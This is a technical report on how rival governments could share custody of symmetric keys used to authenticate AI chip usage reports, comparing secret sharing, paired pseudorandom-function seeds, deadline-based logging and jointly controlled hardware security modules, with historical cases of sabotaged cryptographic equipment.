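# Splitting custody of symmetric chip-verification keys among rival governments

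## Why a state that can check a chip report can also forge one

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed that such chips send out short authenticated messages about themselves, called chip reports, so that governments can tell where the chips are and how heavily their owners use them. A chip report is useful only if its reader can be sure that the chip sent it. One way to provide that assurance, which takes little computation, is a secret key that the chip shares with whoever checks its reports. But anyone who holds the key can also write false reports that nobody can tell from real ones, which matters little between partners but a great deal between rival governments. Splitting custody of the key means letting several governments check the reports while ensuring that no single one of them can forge a report.

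### What a chip would report, and who would read it

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says such reports could cover the amount of computation, the chip's cluster, and its location. A report might contain the chip's serial number, a fingerprint of its firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip), its position, a count of operations since the last report, and a running number that prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new.

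Regulators are the obvious readers of chip reports. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations, but regulators rely on the developer to report that figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found the same reliance on self-reported numbers in the EU, in Britain and in the US reporting rules that Washington revoked in January 2025. Export-control officials want to know where chips go after they are sold. And if states sign an agreement limiting large training runs, each will want to read the reports from chips on the others' territory.

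A rival's word is not enough for that last purpose. A government that hosts a forbidden training run has good reason to deny it and can easily do so. O'Gara and colleagues describe the result as a security dilemma in which each side suspects that the other is breaking the rules, fears falling behind if it alone keeps them, and races ahead. A state that opens its chips to foreign checking also has to worry that a rival will invent a violation as a pretext for sanctions or for leaving the agreement.

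AI chips already authenticate some facts about themselves. Nvidia gives each H100 data-centre chip a unique private key at the factory. On request, the chip signs a statement of its identity, firmware and configuration, and a cloud customer checks the signature against certificates that lead back to Nvidia. This procedure, called attestation, lets customers check that they are renting a genuine, unaltered chip. It does not show a government how many operations the chip has performed, and it requires trust in Nvidia, which a rival of the United States may not trust because it is an American company.

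The H100 has counters for operations, but Ansari rates them weak against an adversary because firmware can access them and Nvidia built them for debugging. Tamper-resistant metering still needs research, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years until enough chips carry it. A scheme for sharing out keys would therefore depend on hardware that isn't finished. It would also establish only who sent a report, not whether the counter inside the chip counted correctly.

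### How the shared-key method works

Cryptographers call the shared-key method a message authentication code, or MAC. It runs in four steps.

1. The chip and the checker receive the same secret key K, a random string of, say, 256 bits.
2. The chip writes a report m and computes a short value, the tag, as t = F(K, m). The function F is public; only K is secret.
3. The chip sends the pair (m, t).
4. The checker receives some pair (m′, t′), which may or may not be what the chip sent. It computes F(K, m′) itself and accepts the report if the result equals t′.

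Two common choices for F are HMAC, which uses a hash function (a function that condenses any input into a short value of fixed length), and CMAC, which uses a cipher such as AES. With a good F, someone who lacks K has no practical way to produce a valid tag for a new report, even after collecting as many valid pairs as they like, including pairs for reports they chose themselves. A blind guess at a 128-bit tag has about a 1 in 3 × 10^38 chance of being correct.

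That guarantee holds only against people without the key. In step 4 the checker computes the correct tag for a report, just as the chip did in step 2. A checker can therefore forge a report by writing its own m*, computing t* = F(K, m*) and presenting the pair. The forgery is identical to what the chip would have sent for that report, so no laboratory could tell the two apart.

Suppose an H100 runs in state A, which limits its own large training runs by agreement with state B. If A holds the symmetric key K, it can run the chip at full speed, up to about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and issue hourly reports that it was idle. If B holds K, it can issue reports that an idle chip was busy.

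Sharing the key also causes a problem when nobody forges a report. Suppose A breaks the agreement and B receives a genuine report that proves it. When B shows the report to other governments, A replies that B made it up, which B could have done because it had the key. The tag convinces B, which knows it forged nothing, but it should not convince anyone else. Designers of private messaging systems sometimes want this deniability, but in arms control it means that a state can detect a violation and be unable to prove it to others.

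A state that can check reports can forge them because it holds K, not because it learns whether a report passes. Suppose K were instead kept in a sealed box that takes in a report with its tag and returns only "accept" or "reject". A state using the box would learn whether a report is genuine but would never see a correct tag that it did not already have. To forge a report, it would have to submit guesses to the box, about 2^127 of them on average for a 128-bit tag. Much of what follows depends on whether rival governments can build something that behaves like this box when none of them trusts the others to build it.

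### Signatures avoid the problem, so why use shared keys at all?

A digital signature lets a state check a report without being able to forge one. The chip holds a private key s and computes a signature σ = Sign(s, m). Everyone else holds the matching public key p and runs Verify(p, m, σ), which returns yes or no. Knowing p does not help anyone sign. A, B and any outsider can check the same report, and B can prove a violation to the world by publishing it. This seems to solve the forgery problem.

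One reason to keep looking is that signature methods may break. A public key in principle determines its private key, which stays secret only because computing it means solving a hard mathematical problem. That problem is factoring large numbers for RSA, the oldest widely used method, and finding a kind of logarithm on a curve for elliptic-curve methods. A large quantum computer would solve both. A MAC key has no public counterpart from which an attacker could compute it. The best general quantum attack on it is a faster form of trial and error, which leaves a 256-bit key about as strong as a 128-bit key is today.

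The other reason is that a chip's hardware may support only one signature method, so the chip cannot switch when that method fails. The clearest evidence comes from a different kind of device, the small security chips called trusted platform modules that are found in many computers. Garrett (2026) notes in *What do we do with keys?* that most modules more than a couple of years old support only RSA with 2,048-bit keys and one elliptic curve, P-256. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

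For AI chips, the hardware argument is weaker than it sounds. The H100 already signs its attestation reports. Public-key circuits can also be small. Ansari describes a proposal for security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors, each able to check elliptic-curve signatures on usage licences. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than one per cent of an H100. These blocks check signatures rather than make them, but their size suggests that the designer of a new AI chip could find room for signing circuits. The chips at risk are those already built, because nobody can replace their signing circuits.

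### What the December 2026 announcements did and did not establish

The fear that public-key methods may break became much more concrete in the first week of December 2026. News coverage conflated several announcements about different things.

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main cryptographic standards meant to withstand quantum computers. One describes a quantum attack on two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA; the other three support the security of lattice methods. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

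More serious news came separately on December 2, in a joint statement from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The agencies wrote that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptography currently in use", though without an "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods immediately. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the government's push.

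A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use. He declined to name them or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The US standards agency, NIST (2026), said in a short statement that it was confident in the post-quantum standards and promised an earlier retirement date for the older ones, also without naming an algorithm (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

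In their own statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that each company had discovered mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods now used online while its researchers were testing unreleased models. According to the statement, the flaws leave NIST's post-quantum standards untouched and put the public in no immediate danger. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and did not disclose which algorithms are weak or what an attack would cost. They also did not mention symmetric ciphers, hash functions or MACs.

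Everything more specific is inference or hearsay, though some of the inference is good. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noted that the NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, but not for RSA. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves, including P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Garrett reached a similar view because the Chrome browser plans to stop trusting certain P-256 certificates soon while still accepting RSA-2048 ones in the same role. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), took the NSA's tolerance of RSA as a sign that AI systems had made no progress on factoring. But Soghoian reports that the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA is affected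 too.

For chip reports, the December news is mainly a reason to replace old signatures with newer ones. Designers should no longer build on 256-bit elliptic curves. Nvidia's attestation uses P-384, which Valsorda thinks may serve as a stopgap. The post-quantum signature standard ML-DSA is unaffected, as are hash-based signatures, whose security rests only on a hash function. The news also supports shared keys as insurance, both for chips that cannot switch and in case the newer signatures fail too. But AI-assisted research can also make progress against symmetric methods. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported a better attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the real one, though the attack affects no system in use.

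### Three states and ten million chips

This report compares the designs using one example, in which three rival states, A, B and C, have agreed to limit large training runs. Each is a host state, with some of the chips on its territory, and each wants to check the chips of the other two. For the arithmetic, we assume that together they host ten million AI chips, equal to a hundred clusters of 100,000 chips, the scale O'Gara and colleagues gave for a single frontier developer. Each chip has its own key, so a thief who extracts one key can forge only that chip's reports.

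Every chip reports once an hour, so ten million chips send about 2,800 reports a second, or 240 million a day. Hourly reporting is not excessive, because a cluster of 100,000 chips running at the H100's peak rate would reach 10^25 operations in about 28 hours. A weekly report could arrive long after the run had ended.

A single checker that holds all the keys needs very little storage or computing power. Ten million 256-bit keys fill 320 megabytes, and one ordinary processor core can compute hundreds of thousands of tags a second. Any serious burden would come from splitting the keys so that no single checker holds them.

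Four tests apply to every design:

1. **Each state can check.** A, B and C can each learn whether a report is genuine without taking a rival's word for it.
2. **No single state can forge.** No state acting alone can produce a report that the others would accept and the chip never sent.
3. **No single state can block or falsify the verdict.** Once a report has arrived, no state can prevent the others from getting an answer, or make them accept a wrong one.
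4. **An outsider can be convinced.** A state that took no part in the checking, or an international body, can satisfy itself that a report is genuine.

The third test applies only "once a report has arrived" because no arrangement of keys can stop a host state from cutting the cable. The agreement itself has to specify how long a chip may go without reporting before that counts as a violation.

Here is how the simplest arrangements fare, on the assumption that the chip keeps its own key secret.

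| Arrangement | Each can check | None can forge | None can block or falsify | Outsider convinced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone holds the MAC keys | No: B and C depend on A | No: A can | No: A can do both | No |
| A, B and C each hold a copy of the same MAC keys | Yes | No: any of them can | Blocking fails, but a forged report yields a false verdict | No |
| The chip signs; everyone has its public key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

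The bottom row is true only while the signature method remains secure. The assumption about the chip also deserves suspicion, since the host state physically possesses the chip and someone had to install the key.

### The designs in contention

No published design appears to split the verification keys of AI chips among rival governments in this way, so a design has to borrow from cryptography, the monitoring of nuclear arms agreements, and key escrow, in which outside parties hold copies of keys for use under agreed conditions. It would rely mainly on three tools. Secret sharing splits a key into pieces, called shares, so that a set number of them can rebuild the key but any smaller number reveal nothing about it. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds a key and uses it only under set rules. Multiparty computation (MPC) is a protocol that lets several parties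 compute a result from secret inputs without showing those inputs to one another.

With these tools, custodian states, which each hold part of the power to check reports, could split each key into shares and combine enough of them when a report needs checking. They could also lock the keys in an HSM that they control jointly, or use MPC so that a quorum (a large enough group of custodians) can jointly accept or reject a report without ever assembling the key. Two alternatives need no common secret. Each chip could share a different key with each state and send each state its own tag, or it could use a signature scheme that is likely to stay secure.

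## Divide the key into shares

The simplest way to keep any one government from holding a MAC key is to split the key into shares that are useless on their own. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) described the standard method and recommended it for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests" who must cooperate. Giving every member a veto can paralyse such a group, so the method lets the designer choose how many members must combine their shares.

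### Two of three states on a straight line

Two points fix a straight line, but one point does not. To let any two of A, B and C recover a key, a dealer hides the key as the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis, then gives each state one point on the line. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, which means that only the remainder after division by that prime counts. With the prime 101 and a toy key of 42, it goes like this:

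1. The dealer picks a random slope, here 17, which gives the line q(x) = 42 + 17x.
2. A receives q(1) = 59, B receives q(2) = 76 and C receives q(3) = 93.
3. A and B pool their shares. The slope is 76 − 59 = 17, so the line crosses the axis at 59 − 17 = 42.

A and C get the same answer, as do B and C. A alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the 101 possible keys fits its share equally well. For example, a key of 42 would require a slope of 17, and a key of 7 would require a slope of 52. To require a quorum of k states instead of two, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1.

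The secrecy of this arrangement rests on a counting argument rather than a hard mathematical problem, so no quantum computer or new attack on public-key methods can weaken it. If one state loses its shares, the other two can carry on. A spy who copies all of one state's shares learns nothing about the keys. Each share is about as long as the key itself, so a state's shares take up about as much space as a full set of keys. The chip needs no changes, because it computes an ordinary tag under an ordinary key. That makes secret sharing attractive for chips already built, provided that the states can agree on who puts the keys in.

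### Using the key gives it away

Suppose A and B want to check a report from a chip in C. They pool their shares on A's computer, rebuild the key K, compute the tag and compare it with the one on the report. Secret sharing protects the key only until this first check, because A now has K. The chip will use K again an hour later, so A can forge any future report from that chip.

Desmedt and Frankel pointed out in *Shared generation of authenticators and signatures* (1991) that sharing a key is not enough for authentication, because using the key reveals it. Rebuilding the key from its shares is harmless only if the chip has stopped using it, which is the idea behind delayed key release.

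Shamir proposed a way for a company's executives to sign cheques jointly. Each executive carries a share of the key on a magnetic card. A signing machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. The machine stores no secret between uses, so it needs no protection against inspection. But it holds the whole key for a moment. A company can trust its own machine to erase the key, but A would have to trust a machine that B might have altered.

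A state can also gain by lying when the key is rebuilt. Suppose A hands over 60 instead of its real share, 59. The rebuilt key comes out as 2 × 60 − 76 = 44, and a genuine report fails the check. If A sees the 44, it knows that adding 1 to its share added 2 to the result, so it subtracts 2 and is the only state with the real key. *On the equivalence of authentication codes and robust (2,2)-threshold schemes* (2019) describes a way to catch such a lie between two parties. One party's share is a secret key. The other's is an encrypted message that contains the shared secret and can be authenticated only with that key. A party that alters its share escapes detection with at most a small probability ε. This catches lying, but it doesn't stop A from keeping a key that it helped rebuild honestly.

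### Computing a tag from the shares

The states need only the correct tag for one report, not the key. Desmedt and Frankel designed schemes in which any k members of an organisation can produce a tag together, fewer than k cannot, and nobody learns the key, even afterwards. Each member sends a partial result to a combiner, which merges the results. Nobody has to trust the combiner with the key.

In one of their schemes, the key is a line in space. Each possible message has its own plane, and the tag is the point where the line crosses that plane. The members' partial results reveal this point but not the rest of the line. The receiver knows the whole line and could therefore forge messages. For chip reports, the roles can be reversed. The chip, which has to know the whole key anyway, takes the receiver's place, and the custodian states take the members' place. Two states can then compute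 the tag a report should have and compare it with the tag it has.

The arithmetic version of this idea is a tag t = am + b, where m is the report written as a number and the pair (a, b) is the key. *Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Wright, Abadi and Puthoor, 2026) combines such tags with Shamir's sharing. Because the formula uses only multiplication and addition, each state can apply it to its own shares to produce a share of the tag.

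Take a = 42, with the same shares as before, and b = 5, which the dealer splits into 35, 65 and 95 for A, B and C. For the report m = 10, still modulo 101:

- The chip computes 42 × 10 + 5 = 425, which leaves 21. That is the tag.
- A computes 59 × 10 + 35 = 625, which leaves 19.
- B computes 76 × 10 + 65 = 825, which leaves 17.
- Together they find where the line through their two results crosses the axis: 2 × 19 − 17 = 21.

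The tags match, and neither state has seen 42 or 5. But the pair is safe for only one report. If the chip used it again for m = 11, the tag would be 63, and the difference between the tags, 63 − 21 = 42, is a. A chip that reports hourly for five years would need 43,800 pairs. With 128-bit numbers, that is 1.4 megabytes of secret memory in each chip and 14 terabytes of shares for each state. The states could easily store their shares, but protecting the secret memory in every chip would be harder.

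The computation takes little computing power. Wright and colleagues had a different use in mind, in which several controllers jointly authorise instructions to a system such as a drone swarm. The slowest configuration they tested took about 0.2 seconds to sign and two seconds to verify on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small hobbyist computer.

### Seeds held in pairs

A reusable key needs a pseudorandom function, which scrambles its input more thoroughly than am + b does. Without the key, nobody can tell the function's outputs from random numbers. Cryptographers believe that HMAC and CMAC behave this way. But the scrambling destroys the simple arithmetic of am + b, so a state can't apply HMAC to its share of the key and get a share of the tag.

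Micali and Sidney (1995), in *A Simple Method for Generating and Sharing Pseudo-Random Functions*, got round this by using several whole keys, which they called seeds, and giving each seed to an overlapping group of parties. With three states there are three seeds:

- A and B hold the seed AB.
- A and C hold the seed AC.
- B and C hold the seed BC.

The shared function combines the three outputs by exclusive-or, an operation (written ⊕) that compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree:

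f(x) = f_AB(x) ⊕ f_AC(x) ⊕ f_BC(x)

Any two states together hold all three seeds and can compute f, but each state alone lacks one. C, for instance, lacks seed AB, so f(x) looks random to C for every new x, however many earlier values C has seen.

Micali and Sidney proposed this for key escrow, as an improvement on the US government's Clipper programme. Each chip's secret key was f(i), where i was the chip's number. When the chip was set up, each trustee gave it the pieces of f(i) that the trustee could compute. If a court later approved a wiretap, the trustees recomputed the pieces and investigators combined them into the key. Micali and Sidney distinguished "gossipy" trustees, who leak what they know, "withholding" trustees, who refuse to help, and "obstructive" trustees, who may also sabotage the set-up. Three states with paired seeds can tolerate one that gossips or withholds.

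Recovering the key is the whole point of a wiretap, but for chip reports it would bring back the original flaw. The next step is not in Micali and Sidney's paper. It adapts their scheme by having the chip keep the pieces apart:

1. At set-up, chip i receives three keys, K_AB = f_AB(i), K_AC = f_AC(i) and K_BC = f_BC(i).
2. For a report m, the chip computes the tag t = F(K_AB, m) ⊕ F(K_AC, m) ⊕ F(K_BC, m), where F is an ordinary MAC function such as HMAC.
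3. To check the report, A derives K_AB and K_AC from its two seeds and the chip's number, and computes the first two outputs itself.
4. A asks B or C for the third output, F(K_BC, m).
5. A combines the three outputs and accepts the report if the result equals t.

If the outputs were only four bits long, say 1011, 0110 and 0100, the tag would be 1001. A would compute the first two and ask for the third.

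No key or seed leaves its holder. A can use the output it receives to check report m, but that output reveals nothing useful about any other report. Each state stores two 256-bit seeds, or 64 bytes, for all ten million chips. However, a thief who steals the seeds of two states can forge reports from every chip. Each chip also has to compute three tags instead of one. The extra computation is trivial, but it requires custom firmware, which makes this design less appealing than plain secret sharing for old chips.

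### Catching a false piece

B or C might send A a wrong output, perhaps to make a genuine report fail. Micali and Sidney offered two defences, and the less demanding one is a majority vote among the holders of each seed. It doesn't work with three states, because each seed has only two holders and any disagreement is a tie. With four states and three holders for each seed, the two honest holders can outvote a single liar.

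Their other defence is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. During set-up, every holder of a seed signs it and gives the signature to the other holders. If two holders later disagree about an output, each must prove that its answer comes from a seed with all the right signatures, without showing the seed. Only an honest holder can do this. The weakness for chip reports is that this defence relies on digital signatures, whereas shared keys were chosen mainly because they would still work if signatures failed. Hash-based signatures would avoid most of this problem.

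Each chip report comes with a tag, which also allows a simpler test. A can ask both B and C for the missing output and, if they disagree, try both answers. If one of them produces the tag on the report, A accepts the report and knows who lied. C can't get a forged report accepted by giving a false answer, because it would need the output of seed AB to choose one that works, and it doesn't have that seed. If neither answer produces the tag, and at most one of the two states is lying, the report is forged. If only one state replies and its answer doesn't produce the tag, A can't tell whether the report is forged or the state lied.

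### How far the scheme stretches

Shamir opened his 1979 paper with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. He called this clearly impractical and invented his scheme to avoid it. Micali and Sidney's seeds work exactly like those padlocks, so the number of seeds grows in the same way.

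*Distributed Pseudo-random Functions and KDCs* (Naor, Pinkas and Reingold, 1999) gives the number of seeds needed when any k of n parties can compute the function but no k − 1 of them can. The scheme needs one seed for each set of k − 1 parties, and everyone outside that set holds it. This number matches a lower bound in Micali and Sidney's paper, so no scheme of this kind can use fewer seeds.

| Custodian states | Quorum | Seeds in total | Seeds held by each state |
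|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 4 | 35 | 20 |
| 11 | 6 | 462 | 252 |
| 50 | 4 | 19,600 | 18,424 |

(The last row is Naor and colleagues' own example. They print 4,606 for the final figure, but their formula gives four times that.)

Computers can easily handle a scheme that would be impractical with padlocks. With eleven custodian states, a chip would compute 462 tags an hour, which would take an ordinary processor core a few milliseconds. Checking 2,800 reports a second would require about 1.3 million tag computations a second, or roughly ten cores. The scheme would be feasible for a treaty among a few rival powers, but not for one with fifty custodians and a large quorum.

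Naor and colleagues also gave two constructions that avoid this growth. One extends the am + b idea to a polynomial that stays secure, even against unlimited computing power, until an attacker has collected a fixed number of outputs. The designer can set that number in the millions, but this requires longer keys. The other splits a single key by Shamir's method, and each server raises a number to the power of its share. This construction is compact, but it relies on the difficulty of a problem closely related to finding logarithms. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, so using the construction for chip reports would defeat the purpose of choosing a symmetric key.

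The best evidence on speed comes from *DiSE* (Agrawal, Mohassel and colleagues, 2018), a system that encrypts data under a key no single server holds and builds on the functions of Naor and colleagues. At a NIST workshop in 2019, Agrawal and colleagues reported that their fastest version, which uses only symmetric methods, could handle up to a million operations a second or, alternatively, finish an operation in under a millisecond with up to 18 parties. That rate is more than 350 times what ten million chips reporting hourly would need. Operations between distant capitals would take longer, since light takes 33 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometres, but that delay would not matter for hourly reports.

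Those speeds don't apply when parties may cheat. *HiSE* (Dey, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) puts the version of DiSE that withstands cheating at a few hundred operations a second at most. That is well below 2,800, though states could divide the chips among ten or so sets of servers. Trying both answers against the tag, as described above, would avoid most of this slowdown.

Later work has mostly strengthened the security guarantees. Mukherjee (2020), in *Adaptively secure Threshold Symmetric-key Encryption*, extended them to attackers who choose which parties to compromise while the system is running, as an intelligence service would. According to Sinha, Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *EQuADiSE*, existing systems with that protection were either vulnerable to quantum computers or had overhead that grew exponentially with the number of parties. Their system uses lattices and is plausibly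 safe against quantum computers, and its overhead grows only linearly. That would help a treaty with dozens of custodians. With three custodians, a system with exponential overhead needs only three seeds, so it makes little sense to put a new lattice function into every chip.

### Every check gives away a correct tag

The paired seeds keep the keys secret, but they let A do more than accept or reject reports. A checks a report by computing the tag it should have, and A can do this for any report, including one it has made up.

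Suppose C is running a forbidden training run and wants to show that one of its chips was idle:

1. C writes a false report m* and attaches any tag at all.
2. C asks B to help check it.
3. B sends the output of the missing key, F(K_AB, m*).
4. C combines this with its own two outputs and obtains the correct tag t*.
5. The check fails, as it should. C then presents m* again, this time with t*, and the others accept it.

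With a sealed box, C would have had to guess the tag, but here it needed only one query. Barring C from querying about its own chips would not be enough, because A could use the same method to make an idle chip in C look busy.

Martin, Pieprzyk and colleagues (2003), in *Threshold MACs*, studied MACs whose key is shared among several parties. In *Security Strengthening of Threshold Symmetric Schemes*, Ebrahimi extended the definition so that the parties jointly check tags as well as make them, and warned that a corrupt party can learn a correct tag during a check. In a scheme for encrypting data, Ebrahimi avoided this problem by replacing the MAC with a digital signature.

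The formal definition of security doesn't rule out the attack either. In Ebrahimi's version, an attacker wins only by producing more valid tags than it could get from the honest parties' answers. A tag that C obtained by asking B therefore doesn't count as a forgery. This definition suits a company whose servers decide who may have a tag, but rival governments need a rule that makes a tag obtained this way worthless.

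### Log first, then check

One such rule requires states to commit to a report before they check it. The version described here is a design for chip reports, not a published protocol. In its simplest form, a state that wants a check must first send the report and its tag to the other custodians, who log both before releasing any outputs. If the check fails, all the states permanently refuse that report, whatever tag it later carries. C can still learn t*, but by then the states will no longer accept m*.

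This simple form has two flaws. If the connection between A and B is down, C can ask B about m*, learn t* and then take the pair to A, which has no record of the failed check. C can also supply the one output that A is missing. The second flaw is that the rule lets a state block genuine reports. If A sees a report from one of C's chips before B does, A can send B the same report with a wrong tag. The check fails, and B refuses the real report when it arrives.

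A deadline fixes both flaws. Each report states its hour, and every state stops accepting reports for that hour at the same moment. No state releases any output for the hour until its log has closed. If the log holds the same report with several tags, the states accept the report as long as one tag is correct.

Under this rule C can't learn t* until it is too late to submit it to anyone, even if A and B can't talk to each other. A wrong tag no longer invalidates a genuine report, because the right tag also counts if it arrives in time. C can still withhold a report from its own chip, as it could under any arrangement of keys. The rule adds a delay of an hour or so and requires reliable clocks. The states should also forward reports to one another before the deadline, so that C can't send a report to A and let B believe the chip sent nothing.

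With these precautions, the paired-seed design passes the first three tests if no more than one state cheats and the other two can reach each other. Each state can check reports, and no state acting alone can forge one, block the answer or falsify it. The design does less well on the fourth test, convincing an outsider. A and B together hold all three seeds, so they could agree on a false report before the deadline and log it with a valid tag. If C accuses them of that, the tag can't show whether C is right. An outsider would have to decide whether A and B are likely to have conspired, which may be easy to believe if they are allies.

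## Lock the key in jointly controlled hardware

The paired seeds need new firmware in every chip and a deadline for each hour's reports, and two custodians who conspire can still forge reports. A sealed box that outputs only "accept" or "reject" would avoid all three problems. The closest existing product is the hardware security module (HSM).

Suppose A, B and C lock all ten million chip keys in one hardware security module (HSM). The module has a command for checking a tag but none for making a tag or exporting a key. Chips compute an ordinary HMAC or CMAC tag, so the design works with chips already built. A state that submits a false report learns only that the report is false. A and B together can do no more than A alone, because neither holds any part of a chip key.

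Arms-control engineers have worked on a similar box. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes instruments for checking plutonium from dismantled Russian warheads without revealing its exact composition. The instrument measures a closed container, and the inspectors see only a green or red light. If anyone opens the casing while a classified item is inside, a watchdog circuit shuts the instrument down and erases its data. Unlike the chip keys, which no state may know, the plutonium's composition is a secret the host state already knows.

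### One check from start to finish

This procedure adapts ordinary HSM practice to chip reports and is not a published design. The chip keys are stored in a 320-megabyte encrypted file. Shamir's method splits the file's decryption key among three smart cards, one for each state, and any two shares are enough to reconstruct it. The cards release their shares only to the module.

1. Officials from two states insert their cards. The module rebuilds the decryption key in protected memory and keeps it there until the session ends.
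2. After each hour, all three states send in the reports they have received. The module merges them into one batch, about two gigabytes if each report takes up 200 bytes.
3. For each report, the module decrypts the chip's key, computes the correct tag and compares it with the tag on the report. It records one bit, 1 for accept or 0 for reject.
4. The module puts out the list of verdicts, 1.25 megabytes long, with a hash of the batch and a running number. It signs all of this with a hash-based signature.
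5. Each state checks the signature, confirms that the hash matches its copy of the batch, and stores the verdicts in its own log.

The module can produce the signature in step 4 because it is new equipment and signs only once an hour. An old AI chip may have no safe way to sign, but the module can combine ten million tags from that chip and others into one signed list that any outsider can check.

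Each state sees the reports, their tags, the verdicts and when the verdicts appear, but not the chip keys or the correct tag for a rejected report. If the module stopped comparing at the first wrong byte, an attacker could try up to 256 values for that byte, notice which one took slightly longer to reject, and move on to the next. The attacker could then forge a 16-byte tag in at most 4,096 guesses, instead of 2^127 on average. The module therefore has to compare every byte every time and release its verdicts on a fixed schedule.

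Changing the module's firmware should require approval from all three states, even though two cards are enough to check a report. Otherwise, two states could load new firmware with a command that exports the keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding to AI chips a monitoring processor that accepts an update only if enough named stakeholders approve it.

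If the hardware works as described, this design passes all four tests, except for the risk that its only module breaks or someone cuts the power. It does better at convincing outsiders than any design in the previous section. These results all depend on the hardware, and therefore on where it is kept and who built it.

### Neutral ground or one module in each capital?

The states could put a single module in a neutral country, where officials from all three watch it around the clock. No custodian is ever alone with it, which makes a physical attack difficult. But the neutral country could cut the power or seize the building, and a fire would leave everyone without verdicts. A second module at another site would remove most of that risk, though the keys could then leak from either site.

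If each capital has a module, every state gets its own answers and no rival can block them, provided that the module stays unlocked or needs only its owner's card for routine checks. But each state then has years alone with a module that contains the keys. It can X-ray the module, probe it and practise on spare copies, and the other states may never find out if it succeeds.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish enclosures that show signs of tampering from those that respond to it. They consider the first kind sufficient for verifying past use of AI chips, because a cheat would have to open many devices without leaving traces. That reasoning does not apply to a checking module, because opening it once would expose every key inside. The module has to erase its keys before an intruder reaches them, even if the intruder is a national laboratory.

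Two measures would limit the danger. The first is to give A's module only the keys of chips in B and C, since A has no need to check its own chips. If A broke into the module, it could then fake violations by B, but it could not use the stolen keys to hide its own training run. The second is to let rivals build the casing. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two blocs could make the secure enclosures for each other's AI chips. Similarly, B and C would build the casing around A's module, and they would have good reason to make it strong.

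### Whoever builds the module may be able to open it

The objection to a shared HSM is that rivals would have to trust its builder not to sabotage it, and the history of cryptographic products gives them little reason to. A dishonest builder could hide a transmitter in the module, make it accept any report that contains a certain string, or make it generate predictable keys. It could also leak the decryption key by having the module release verdicts a millisecond early or late, signaling one bit each hour and all 256 bits in 11 days.

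Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan, according to The Washington Post's *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries* (2020), which the Daily Herald reprinted. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* reports that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company in equal shares from 1970, and that the CIA owned it alone from 1994. Many of the machines had deliberately weakened encryption, which let the owners read customers' messages.

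Switzerland's role matters most for a module on neutral ground. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services, found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known about the ownership and the weak machines since 1993. The service let the exports continue and collected technical details so that it could break the encryption too. Swiss federal police investigated the company in 1994 and 1995 but could not establish who owned it. The committee observed that foreign services have an interest in using Swiss companies as cover because other countries regard Switzerland as neutral.

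Crypto AG apparently never sold weak machines to the Swiss government, which had the expertise to examine the company's machines and influence their design. The Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation concluded that a state can be sure only of encryption equipment that a domestically owned company develops and makes at home. If A, B and C all applied that standard, no single module could satisfy all three.

In the second case, the flaw was in a public standard. Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that the NSA designed and NIST standardised. It uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at each step. The generator multiplies Q by s to produce its output and P by s to produce the next secret number. If whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ, they can multiply the output point sQ by d to get sP, which reveals the next secret number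 and all later output. The generator omits a few bytes of each output, but Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, calculated that in one widely used product an attacker would have only 65,536 possibilities to try. As far as anyone has shown publicly, people who don't know d would have to break elliptic-curve cryptography to find it.

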